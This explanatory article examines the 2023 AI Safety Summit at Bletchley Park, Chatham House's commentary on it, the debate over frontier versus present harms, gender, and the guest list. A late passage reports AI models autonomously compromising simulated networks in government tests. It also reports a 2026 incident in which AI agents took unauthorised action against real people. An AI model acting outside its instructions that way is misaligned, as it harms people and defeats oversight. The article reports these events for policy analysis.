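# Isabella Wilkinson and Chatham House on the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park

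## The summit and what Chatham House published about it

The United Kingdom hosted the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Government leaders and ministers attended, along with academics, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and civil society organisations such as charities, unions and campaign groups. On the first day the governments agreed a non-binding statement on AI risks, the Bletchley Declaration. Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, published several short pieces about the summit and has returned to the subject since. Isabella Wilkinson, a research fellow there who works on the international politics of technology, is named on little of this material, so attributing each text takes some care.

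Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government announced the summit in June 2023. Some critics responded that it added one more process to a crowded field, according to Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023). Chloe Smith, then the technology secretary, described the plans by video at a Chatham House event on AI governance the same year. The venue, Bletchley Park, was the home of Britain's wartime codebreakers, and the UK government's *About the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) notes its place in the history of computing.

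The UK government explained its reasons for holding the summit in an introductory guide, *AI Safety Summit* (2023). It expected models many times more powerful than existing ones to appear soon. Even developers found it hard to predict what such models would be able to do, and by default a wide range of people could get hold of them, including some who meant harm. The government's five objectives were a shared understanding of the risks, a continuing process of international collaboration, safety measures for individual organisations, joint research on matters such as testing and standards, and a demonstration of what safe AI could do for the world. The objectives did not include a treaty or an international regulator.

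### Frontier AI and the two kinds of risk

The summit's subject was "frontier AI". The government used the term for "highly capable general-purpose AI models", meaning models that can handle many kinds of task and are at least as capable as the most advanced ones of the day. The definition contains no fixed threshold of computing power or skill, so the set of models it covers changes whenever a developer releases a better one.

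In autumn 2023, "frontier AI" referred mainly to large language models, which developers train to predict the next word in a text and then refine for particular uses. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the summit, names the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples. The most capable models each cost tens of millions of pounds to develop, so only a few well-resourced organisations could build them. AI agents, systems that take long sequences of actions towards a goal without human help, still failed at most tasks and often got stuck in loops, so much of the concern at Bletchley was about models that did not yet exist.

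The official documents differ slightly on what counts as frontier AI. The discussion paper leaves out powerful "narrow" systems (those that perform one task or a small set of tasks), such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold. The introductory guide and the Declaration include narrow systems with dangerous capabilities.

The government chose two categories of risk within this field. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for a dangerous purpose, and the guide's examples are biological attacks, cyberattacks and interference with critical systems. Loss of control is harm done by a system that acts against the intentions of its developers or users when they cannot correct it. The guide is vague on this second category, referring only to advanced systems "that we would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions". Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner,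 was clearer at a Chatham House event a week before the summit. He said that nobody yet knew how to build an AI system that would reliably behave as intended, and that competition pushed developers to move fast anyway.

The two categories did not include misinformation, discrimination or mass automation. The government called these issues serious but thought they were better handled through national laws and existing forums, including the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Council of Europe and the G7. The main dispute about the summit's agenda became whether this division was sensible.

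### The two days at Bletchley Park

The government published the programme, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), on 16 October. It scheduled four roundtables on risk for the first day, covering misuse, sudden leaps in capability as developers scale up their models, loss of control, and the effects of frontier AI on society. The last of these included election disruption, crime, bias and global inequality, so present harms had a small place on the agenda. Four more roundtables covered what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. The developers' session was about "responsible capability scaling", under which a company defines risk thresholds and commits in advance to specific safeguards.

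On the second day Sunak convened a smaller group of governments, companies and experts, mainly to discuss safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the European Union (EU) and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. China had joined the Declaration the day before but is not on this list.

The commitments were fairly soft. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the countries committed to develop state-led testing "depending on their circumstances", and the companies agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models. The UK presented its new AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a government body for testing advanced models, as a first contribution. Countries also backed a "State of the Science" report on frontier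 AI, with Bengio as chair.

Participants raised stronger measures but left them for later meetings. Several thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Others suggested that developers might have to prove some models safe before deployment, or that governments should test models early in training as well as after it. South Korea and France agreed to host the next summits.

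### The Bletchley Declaration

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is short and covers more ground than the summit's agenda. The signatories begin with AI already in use in daily life, including housing, employment, health and justice. They list human rights, fairness, bias and privacy among the matters that need attention, and call all of these "critically important". They then turn to frontier AI, where they see "particular safety risks" from intentional misuse and from unintended problems of control.

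They attribute these risks partly to the fact that nobody fully understands what the models can do, which makes their behaviour hard to predict. They are most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, along with the amplification of disinformation. The document's strongest phrase, "serious, even catastrophic, harm", refers to the potential effects of frontier models' most significant capabilities. Some press coverage overstated this. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), for example, reported agreement that AI in general poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity.

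The signatories say that everyone involved has a part to play in AI safety, but that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems. Developers should meet it through safety testing, evaluations and other suitable measures. The governments "encourage" them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities, but the text does not require companies to do so and contains no penalties or deadlines. Each country may set its own policies according to its circumstances and laws.

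The provisions on future work are similarly loose. The governments resolve to support an international research network on frontier AI safety, keep cooperating through existing forums and future summits, and bring in more countries. They also look forward to meeting again in 2024.

Reports of the number of signatories vary because they count the EU differently. The official list had 29 entries, made up of 28 countries and the EU. In its press release of 1 November, the UK government (2023) counted 28 countries plus the EU. Silicon UK wrote of "twenty-eight governments" but named the EU among the countries that had agreed. A note at the end of the Declaration extends the words "governments" and "countries" to international organisations, which would make the total 29. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, bringing the list to 29 countries and the EU.

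### Isabella Wilkinson

Wilkinson came to AI governance from cybersecurity. She studied international relations and history at the London School of Economics, then democracy and governance at Georgetown University. Her Chatham House staff profile, *Isabella Wilkinson*, lists an earlier post as research associate in the International Security Programme, where she covered cybersecurity, cybercrime and gender. She also worked on the editorial team of the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. In a contributor's note, Wilkinson says she was a visiting fellow at The Hague Program for International Cybersecurity in 2023, the year of the summit.

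A research paper published seven months after the summit gives a good idea of this earlier work. In *The role of the private sector in combatting gendered cyber harms*, Wilkinson, Hofstetter and colleagues (2024) examine how technology companies cause or reduce digital harms that affect people differently according to gender. They distinguish hate speech, data breaches and state overreach, and argue that one harm tends to set off another. For instance, police in the Middle East and North Africa have used data from dating apps to target LGBTIQ+ people, so a loss of privacy led to state persecution.

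The paper traces the cause to design. Companies often build for an assumed male user, which is why virtual reality headsets were too heavy for the average woman. More seriously, a feature that earns money can also help an abuser. According to the paper, most companies do not intend this but have little commercial reason to test for it. Public criticism, regulation and the wish to keep customers can push them to redesign their products.

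The evidence is a set of case studies, some of them small. One rests on six interviews with queer social media users in Nigeria and South Africa, several of whom distrusted TikTok because its recommendation system could suddenly show their posts to a vast audience. The interviews illustrate how a recommendation system can create distrust, but they cannot show how common that experience is. Another case concerns Indian police forces that take reports of harassment over WhatsApp. Wilkinson and colleagues usefully caution that such a service will miss many of the people it is for, because only 29 per cent of Indian women own a smartphone, against 48 per cent of men. AI is a side issue in the paper, though the authors mention sexual deepfakes and warn that generative AI could amplify gendered harms.

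Wilkinson is now a research fellow in the Digital Society Programme, where she works on disinformation and on the geopolitics of technology governance, especially of AI. She is also writing a doctorate at Oxford on how companies act together where governments and institutions make decisions about global AI governance. Her department, the Blavatnik School of Government, describes the doctorate's focus as the security of advanced AI systems. The subject is close to what happened on the summit's second day, when competing developers met with governments and accepted a common plan for testing.

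### The texts and their authors

Chatham House has a standing rule that it "does not express opinions of its own" and that authors are responsible for their publications. An article without a known author is therefore weak evidence of the institute's views and no evidence of Wilkinson's.

Olivia O'Sullivan, director of the UK in the World Programme, published the first relevant text, *AI Safety Summit*, on 29 September 2023 in the institute's magazine, *The World Today*. O'Sullivan (2023) argued that Britain should use the meeting to take on a problem-solving role in AI governance. She was the institute's most visible voice on the summit and chaired the public discussion at which Bengio spoke. Wilkinson was not on the panel.

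*The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* followed on 26 October. It is an expert comment, Chatham House's format for short signed articles on current events, and discusses what the meeting could realistically achieve. Its author is unknown. The wording resembles O'Sullivan's remarks at the public discussion, including a nearly identical line about most of the world not fitting into the American, Chinese and European blocs, but colleagues borrow each other's phrases, so the resemblance does not prove that she wrote it. Chatham House published a second expert comment, *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), on 30 October. Its author is also unknown.

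The text closest to Wilkinson's interests came out on the summit's opening day. In *Gender is the missing frontier at the UK's AI Safety Summit*, Swali (2023) objected that talk of catastrophe was drawing attention away from everyday harms to women and marginalised genders. Amrit Swali, who was a research associate in the International Security Programme, is the only named author, and no known byline or citation credits Wilkinson. Wilkinson could have contributed, since she covered gender in the same programme and she and her co-authors thanked Swali for feedback in their 2024 paper, but this evidence is circumstantial.

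On 3 November the institute released an episode of its podcast *Independent Thinking* (2023) about the summit. O'Sullivan took part with Alex Krasodomski of the Digital Society Initiative, and Wilkinson was again not among the speakers. She has no known article, interview or talk about the summit from November or December 2023.

Two later texts are part of the debate over the summits that followed Bletchley. One is an expert comment of 18 February 2026, whose author has not been established. The other is *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a March 2026 paper by Wilkinson and three colleagues and the earliest relevant text that is certainly hers.

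## Should the summit have put catastrophic risks first?

### The argument about gender

In the comment on gender, Swali argued that people who make decisions about AI safety should not put "abstract, existential risks" ahead of harms that individuals and communities already suffer. Swali was partly criticizing Sunak, who had recently warned in a speech that AI could help people build chemical or biological weapons. Swali thought such warnings were alarmist.

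The argument is that developers train AI systems on records of societies that already treat people unequally, so the systems tend to repeat that treatment. The summit's programme mentioned "global inequalities" but not gender. Swali wanted the delegates to ask how each risk on the agenda would affect people of different genders, and how gender combines with race and other parts of a person's identity.

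Swali discusses three of the programme's four roundtables on risk in this way. On misuse, Swali notes that biological weapons can severely damage reproductive health and fertility, so they affect women and men differently. Cybercrime also has gendered forms, and Swali expected frontier AI to make them worse by helping people create deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), sexually harass women and children online, and invade their privacy.

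The main evidence on unpredictable advances comes from public administration, where critics have accused systems in UK government departments of withdrawing benefits and refusing marriage licences on biased grounds. This fits the heading poorly, because a biased benefits system is a familiar failure in an existing tool rather than a sudden leap in what a model can do. Swali's remark about openly released models is closer to the subject. Anyone can misuse them, but they could also narrow the gap between men's and women's access to technology.

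Swali discusses the integration of AI into society and lists medical models that miss disease in women, genetic research based largely on white people, and criminal justice systems trained on skewed records of imprisonment. The fear is of a global divide in which AI works well for some societies and badly for others. Swali does not discuss the roundtable on loss of control, although it came closest to the existential fears that the comment criticises.

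Swali's proposals are modest and would have fitted into the planned sessions. Swali asked developers to adopt feminist principles of data collection, which might keep harmful material out of training data, and to consider the workers who filter such material, since OpenAI has faced accusations of exploiting people who did this for ChatGPT. Policymakers were to map the harms to particular groups and press for attention to gender in the new AI Safety Institute. Swali saw gender equality as a subject on which countries could agree, because it is already one of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. However, Swali did not describe a test that a developer could run or a standard that a regulator could enforce.

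The comment contains two separate claims. The first is that present harms should not rank below catastrophic ones, and the second is that the risks of frontier AI themselves fall differently on women and men. A person can reject the first and still accept the second. For example, someone who thinks that engineered pandemics are the worst danger from AI has good reason to ask how a pathogen affects fertility, and asking would not change the summit's scope.

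The claim about priority is harder to establish. It depends on how to weigh a certain, limited harm against an uncertain and much larger one, and on whether talk of catastrophe diverts effort from present harms. Swali asserts that it does but gives no evidence. Most of the comment's examples are evidence that present harms are real, which the government did not deny.

### What the examples show

Swali does not name the liver disease study, but the description fits *Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms* by Straw and Wu (2022). Straw and Wu, from University College London, used a public dataset of 583 patient records from India. The records covered 441 men and 142 women, and 416 of the patients had liver disease. They rebuilt four types of statistical model that other researchers had used to predict the disease, mainly from blood tests. They trained each model on 70 per cent of the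 records, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results of 100 such runs.

The models were right 71 to 79 per cent of the time, and three of the four were slightly more accurate for women than for men. But their false negative rate, the share of ill patients classed as healthy, was higher for women. The table shows the gap in percentage points before and after Straw and Wu evened out the numbers of women and men.

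| Model | Original data | Equal numbers of women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 24.1 | 29.2 |
| Random forest | 21.0 | 12.9 |
| Gaussian naïve Bayes | 19.3 | 19.8 |
| Support vector machine | 2.6 | −4.6 |

The support vector machine's gap on the original data was small enough to be due to chance. But when Straw and Wu repeated the work with only the five most useful measurements, all four models missed more illness in women than in men. The rate of missed illness was higher for women in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and data.

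Adding women to the data did not reliably fix the problem, perhaps because the researchers did it by generating artificial records, most of them of healthy women. In the balanced data, only 31 per cent of the women had the disease, compared with 54 per cent of the men, so a model could learn to expect illness less often in women. That may be why the gap for logistic regression grew.

The study is good evidence of a flaw in these models but much weaker evidence of harm to patients. The dataset has only 92 women with liver disease, so each test on the original data included about 28. Straw and Wu also used reconstructions of published models and did not follow patients in any hospital. *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* reports that heart disease models also missed more cases in women. In *Artificial intelligence predicts sex-specific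 risk of metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease*, a study of fatty liver disease, training separately for each sex improved predictions for men, but predictions for women remained poor.

The liver models were not frontier AI. Each did a single task using a small table of numbers, and the government included narrow systems in the summit's scope only if they had dangerous capabilities. The study therefore supports Swali's view that AI already treats women worse in some settings, but it cannot show how the risks of frontier models differ between women and men.

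The recruitment example is less detailed. Swali writes that the use of AI has already led to fewer women being recommended for jobs, but names no tool, employer or study, so a reader cannot tell how large the effect was or what kind of system caused it. The claim is still plausible. In its discussion paper for the summit, the UK government listed recruitment among the fields where biased AI can do profound damage. It added that deleting gender from the training data rarely helps, because a model can infer gender from names and other details.

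### The case for a narrow summit

The UK government counted present harms as part of AI safety. Its introductory guide describes safety as preventing and mitigating many types of harm from AI, including psychological and economic harm, to individuals as well as nations. The government chose a narrower agenda for the summit, a single meeting of around 100 people, which it wanted to be "complementary and not duplicative" of the forums that already dealt with bias and misinformation.

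Officials also pointed to their work on other harms. Sunak said the AI Safety Institute would explore every kind of risk, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, as Computer Weekly reported. In another paper on frontier AI, the UK government called the importance of mitigating today's risks "very substantial", but left the details to other publications.

Some analysts found the focus useful. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Michael Frank, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, praised the government for defining the summit's scope precisely and judged the summit a substantive contribution to AI governance. Frank noted that existing forums either dealt mainly with other aspects of AI or consisted of advanced economies. Nine countries at Bletchley, among them China, Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia, did not belong to the G7, the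 OECD or the Global Partnership on AI. This supports the case for a new meeting on frontier risks. It also weakens the government's argument that other forums already covered present harms, because those nine countries did not belong to three of the main ones.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI at Cambridge, argued that governments should act before the worst risks arrive. In the University of Cambridge's *The AI Summit was a promising start*, he said that more data and computing power yield more capable models, whose unexpected abilities sometimes come to light only months after release. His team had compared the safety policies of six large AI companies with the government's outline of best practice and found that none met all the standards. But he shared part of Swali's concern, writing in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023) that attention to frontier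 AI "must not detract" from work on concrete harms, many of which affect vulnerable communities.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, made a better argument for Swali's claim about priority than Swali did. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Martin defended the summit, saying the alternative was no meeting at all. But he recalled that governments had once prepared for a "Cyber 9/11", a catastrophic attack that never came, and had paid less attention to the flawed software behind everyday data theft and disruption. He feared that exaggerated talk of extinction would misdirect effort in the same way. The comparison comes from one field and does not prove that AI policy will repeat the mistake, but it shows how it could, since officials have limited time and the most frightening scenario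 can take too much of it.

Other critics objected to the government's terms. Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, said in a speech at the US embassy in London that losing healthcare because of a faulty algorithm is existential for an older person. Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation critical of large technology companies, made a similar point at the summit. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) asked "safety for whom?" and warned against excusing systems already on the market while governments focused on frontier models. In July, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had called "frontier model" a "moving-target term" that lets existing models escape regulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*.

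Harris's example makes the harm to people vivid, but it does not show which risks should come first. A government dividing money and staff between risks must still consider how many people each could hurt, how badly, and how likely that is. The critics have a point about likelihood. Frank observed that AI will certainly spread through society, with bias and job losses among the dangers, whereas "rogue AI" may never appear.

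### Gender and bias in the Declaration

The Bletchley Declaration does not contain the words "gender", "women" or "sex". The signatories come closest to mentioning gender when they refer to the Sustainable Development Goals and affirm the "necessity and urgency" of addressing issues such as fairness, human rights and bias.

That language partly answers Swali's complaint about priority, but the UK government text still puts frontier risks first. The signatories call work on those risks "especially urgent", and their agenda for future cooperation focuses on frontier AI, covering shared evidence on its risks, national policies to reduce them, and tools for testing. They also recognise bias and make a general promise to cooperate on it through existing forums, but they don't set out a comparable programme of work.

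The Declaration does not address Swali's other claim, that frontier risks affect women and men differently. It mentions bias only in its passage on AI in general. Officials could easily have made the connection, since their own discussion paper mentions gender in a passage on bias in frontier models. They suggest there that discrimination can count as an alignment problem, because the system is behaving in a way its developers did not intend. On that view, a biased model is a mild case of the failure that the summit's session on loss of control was about.

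The delegates went a little further in private discussion. According to the UK government's summaries of the roundtables, participants in the session on society concluded that known frontier AI poses "an existential threat" to democracy, human rights, fairness and equality. They also recommended that tests of AI models cover social effects. Participants in the session on loss of control concluded that current models posed no existential risk, though nobody could rule one out for future systems. The summaries do not mention gender either.

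### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

It was fair to call the frontier risks uncertain in 2023, when AI agents still failed at most tasks. Since then, tests have shown that AI systems can carry out cyberattacks by themselves, which was one of the dangers the government chose for the agenda.

The AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks to test whether AI models can break into them. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended one, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In December the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave results for its hardest network so far, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title compromised it without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

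Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts, and that the quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes at an estimated cost of $50. The conditions favoured the models because the institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The results therefore do not show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a real company. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre still took the results seriously enough to tell organisations to reassess their resilience.

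There is also some evidence on loss of control. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a 2026 incident in which AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. This was far from a catastrophe, but it was a real case of AI systems acting outside their instructions, which in 2023 was mostly limited to laboratory examples and forecasts.

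Sexual deepfakes support Swali's side of the dispute. In January 2026 Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, opened an investigation into the social network X over its chatbot Grok. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes Ofcom on "deeply concerning reports" that people were using Grok to make and share undressed images of others, and sexualised images of children. Ofcom could fine X up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever was greater. In June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation still found explicit material on Grok after its developer had promised to improve.

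By September, Ofcom (2026) was warning technology companies that they had weeks left to put in place measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. It presented the measures as protection for women and girls. It was still issuing updates on Grok in October, in *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026).

Swali had predicted this harm under the heading of frontier misuse, and the technology here was much closer to the frontier than a liver-disease model is. In 2023 the government left the image generator DALL·E 3 out of its discussion paper because it was a narrow system. By 2026 people could produce sexual deepfakes by asking a general-purpose chatbot. These reports do not give the numbers of female and male victims, but the regulator's emphasis on women and girls and the famous women in the June report suggest that women were harmed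 more, as Swali expected.

The evidence therefore supports Swali's claim about who gets hurt more strongly than the claim about priority. Frontier risks are no longer "abstract", and a 2023 summit that left them out would have missed something important. The deepfakes undermine the government's division between frontier risks for the summit and social harms for other forums, because general-purpose models can now cause both. National regulation did respond to Grok, as the government had said it should, but only after people had been harmed.

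It is unclear whether the attention to catastrophic risks took effort away from present harms. The AI Security Institute has worked on both to some extent. Its blog has many posts on cyberattacks, biological risks and the control of AI agents, and it also describes a project with government and outside experts to prevent AI-generated child sexual abuse material. But no title or summary posted there between February 2024 and October 2026 mentions gender or bias, though Sunak had named bias when he announced the institute and Swali had asked it to take up gender.

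## Who was invited and what would have counted as success

### The guest list

The dispute over priorities was partly a dispute about who attended, since a trade unionist and an AI executive would probably have raised different dangers. The official list, which the UK government updated on the eve of the summit, names organisations rather than people. It has 27 governments besides the host, 40 companies and industry bodies, 46 academic and civil society organisations, and seven multilateral bodies such as the United Nations (UN). Chatham House was not on the list. The UK government said about 150 people came.

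Europe and Asia were well represented. The list included three African governments (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) but only one from Latin America (Brazil), and none from Central Asia, the Caribbean or the Pacific islands.

The academic and civil society guests were less varied. About three-quarters of their organisations were based in the UK or the US. The only African one was the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, and the only Latin American one was the National University of Córdoba in Argentina. The category also grouped the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, with a large funder (Open Philanthropy) and a British state research agency, so the figure of 46 overstates the number of independent campaigners and charities. The guest list included no trade unions.

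Perrigo (2023) reported in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* that Vidushi Marda, a Bangalore-based delegate from the non-profit REAL ML, asked why a supposedly global conversation had drawn mostly American and British civil society. Marda added that most of the important decisions were opaque even to the people in the room.

### China's invitation

Liz Truss, a former prime minister from Sunak's party, wrote to urge him to reconsider China's invitation and work with allies instead. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, replied that a government serious about AI had to make some attempt to work with every leading AI country, China included.

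The objectors could point to the government's own record, which the Chatham House comment of 30 October recounts. Ministers had called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge", kept the Chinese company Huawei out of Britain's 5G network, and joined allies in blaming Chinese state-backed hackers for a worldwide cyberattack in 2021. The comment's author still favoured inviting China because it was one of the leading countries in AI, had already written detailed rules for the technology, and used AI in ways that illustrated some of the risks.

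China accepted its invitation, but its attendance remained in doubt. The US had just tightened its export controls on advanced AI chips, and a day later President Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposed such measures. At a Chatham House discussion the week before the summit, Zoe Kleinman, the BBC's technology editor, thought the greater danger was that China would stay away and leave "a cosy room full of US Big Tech mates".

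China came and signed the Declaration. Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences were also on the guest list. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, said this proved wrong both those who had opposed the invitation and those who had thought agreement with China impossible. China's signature disproved the second group's prediction. But Truss had objected on principle to working with China's government, and a signature on a non-binding text does not address that objection. The second day's testing plan left China out, and Sunak described it as an agreement among "like-minded governments" and companies.

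A year later, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American research institute, reported that China's leaders repeatedly praised Bletchley's role and that concern about catastrophic risks had grown in China's AI community. The summit may have contributed to that concern, but the timing alone does not show that it did.

### The open letter

Cantwell-Corn (2023) reports in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* that on 30 October more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners wrote to Sunak, calling the summit "a missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress, Britain's main federation of unions, coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. Amnesty International and several international union federations signed it.

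The signatories complained that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, while the companies building frontier systems were helping to shape the rules. The full text, which the TUC published, cites harms such as losing a job because of an algorithm or being unfairly profiled for a loan because of a postcode. The signatories wanted people exposed to such harms to have an "equal seat at the table" at the summit and in the work after it.

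The signatories called civil society's involvement "selective and limited" rather than absent, which was accurate because two of them, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, were on the guest list. Their case was strongest on trade unions. The organisers invited 40 industry bodies but no union, although the TUC's member unions had 5.5 million members. The UK government pointed to earlier discussions with a wider group, hosted by the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade association techUK. None of these hosts represents workers, and all four also had places at the summit.

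An invitation did not guarantee influence either. Kak, who attended for AI Now, told Perrigo that industry had captured the conversation. But she welcomed what she thought was a late widening of the summit's scope to include nearer-term risks. The letter cannot have been the only cause of that change, because the published programme already had a session on society.

Swali made a similar complaint in the comment on gender, calling the summit's exclusivity "an obstacle to meaningful multistakeholder input". Swali hoped that delegates could partly make up for it by discussing gender in the breakout sessions, but there is little sign that the sessions changed the discussion much. The roundtable summaries do not mention gender. The chair's summary of the whole summit records support for removing barriers faced by "women and minority groups" but includes no specific commitment to removing them.

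### The case for a small meeting

Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, attributed the plan to invite only 100 people to the small venue, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. Speed was one of the better reasons, as the government held the summit less than five months after announcing it. *After the Summit* (2023), a speech by a member of the UN's new advisory body on AI, praised the organisers for working fast and for avoiding the superficial event that many people had feared.

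Another reason was that private firms build most frontier AI, so any rules will have to bind them and draw on what they know, as the Chatham House comment of 26 October points out. Katie O'Donovan, Google's UK director of public policy, said at the Chatham House discussion that she could not see how a summit would succeed without the companies. Google obviously had an interest in being there, but she was right, because only the developers could agree to let governments test their models before release.

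The argument from candour is harder to assess because the main discussions were private, so the evidence comes from people who were there. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, describes a closing session where Sunak, Harris and other leaders discussed with the heads of AI companies how to decide when a model is dangerous and how countries could check that others were keeping their promises. Cuéllar thought the trust built around the summit was arguably as important as the commitments, since many of the ministers, officials and executives were meeting for the first time.

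Cuéllar was not neutral, because he was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, whose staff had helped the UK with parts of the summit. He also overstated the result by writing that China had signed the commitment on testing. Margetts (2023), an Oxford political scientist, is more persuasive on this point because the narrow focus on existential risk had lowered her expectations. In *Professor Helen Margetts shares her insights on the AI Safety Summit*, she found the roundtables of 35 people well chaired, and the private conversations useful because the participants were senior enough to take work forward.

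A larger meeting would not necessarily have served the missing groups better. The Geneva Graduate Institute describes a big UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in 2026, where visa problems kept some people away and events overlapped. A side event on gender and AI drew mostly women who already agreed that the subject mattered. Still, the UK could have kept to 150 guests and given a few of the industry places to unions or African universities without losing much speed or candour.

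### Chatham House's tests of success

The Chatham House comment of 26 October is useful because it set out tests of success before the summit took place. Its author did not expect a new regulatory system, but thought the summit and the AI Safety Institute could succeed if they established a shared international understanding of the major risks, offered models for filling gaps in governments' knowledge, and started a process that gave due prominence to the Global South and other states with little AI capacity. Another test was momentum, both in the UK and abroad, where a credible next host would be a good sign.

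These aims conflict. The author notes that any system of governance faces a trade-off between including everyone and moving quickly, and that the problem is acute for frontier AI because only a few rich countries and companies can build it, while its risks may affect everyone. In one model, drawn from civil aviation, a small group of countries could adopt minimum standards and then restrict trade in AI with states that did not meet them. This would be fairly quick and have some force, but outsiders would face rules they had not written. A UN working group on cybersecurity is closer to the other extreme. It has pushed governments to learn about the subject and state their positions, but it cannot enforce anything.

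Bengio suggested at the Chatham House discussion that governments could ease the problem without waiting for a complete global system. They could begin with simple national measures, such as a register of the largest models, and give developing countries a voice through the UN.

The summit met the test of shared understanding in a limited sense. The Declaration gave the US, China and the other signatories a common description of the risks. Sunak said every nation represented had signed it, although New Zealand was on the guest list and joined it only later. But the signatories did not agree on how serious each risk was. The UK government recorded "a range of views" on which risks should come first, and delegates disagreed about whether developers should release powerful models openly.

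The AI Safety Institute was the main response to the test about gaps in knowledge. Sunak announced it on the day the comment appeared, arguing that only developers were testing their own models and that governments should not let them mark "their own homework". It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, in which the government had already invested £100 million. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment", and the institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI.

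Other governments could copy this approach, and the US announced its own institute during the summit. According to the UK government, the governments in the testing talks also planned to exchange staff and, when it was safe, to share results with countries where a model would be deployed. The companies' commitments were vaguer. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already promised Britain early access in June, and Perrigo noted that Sunak did not explain what the new agreement added. He also did not say whether officials would receive a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, or could only send it questions.

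Isabella Wilkinson co-wrote *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026; the first author is Rowan Wilkinson), which points out that the British institute's initial £100 million over two years is less than major AI companies spend in a week. The companies are far richer, but testing a model costs far less than building one, and the institute's recent cyber tests show that it can examine the most capable systems. The paper makes a more important point about legal power, which is that most regulators still depend on what developers report or on access that developers grant voluntarily. The summit therefore helped a few governments to learn more, but it did not give them a right to the information.

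The summit's results for the Global South were weak. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda were invited and had a say in the general statement. The chair's summary mentions the problems of countries that cannot build AI but will feel its effects, and the UK and its partners announced £80 million for responsible AI in Africa. However, none of the seven countries was among the ten the UK government listed for the testing talks, so they had no say in the summit's most practical agreement.

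**Momentum.** The October comment expressed the hope that the next host would be either "a similar AI power" or a partnership with countries that lacked their own AI capacity. South Korea and France fit the first description but not the second. Sunak expected both meetings in 2024, but the French one took place in 2025. In the UK, momentum did not lead to a general law on AI. Sunak had said he would not "rush to regulate", and Wilkinson and colleagues note that the next government promised regulation but then concentrated on attracting American investment.

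### The expert report and the climate panel

The October comment also described a more distant outcome, in which the AI Safety Institute would be the forerunner of something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). An independent, international body of experts would advise governments on the pace of AI development and the scale of the risks. Sunak cited the IPCC the same day when he proposed a global expert panel, but he kept the panel's report separate from the institute's testing.

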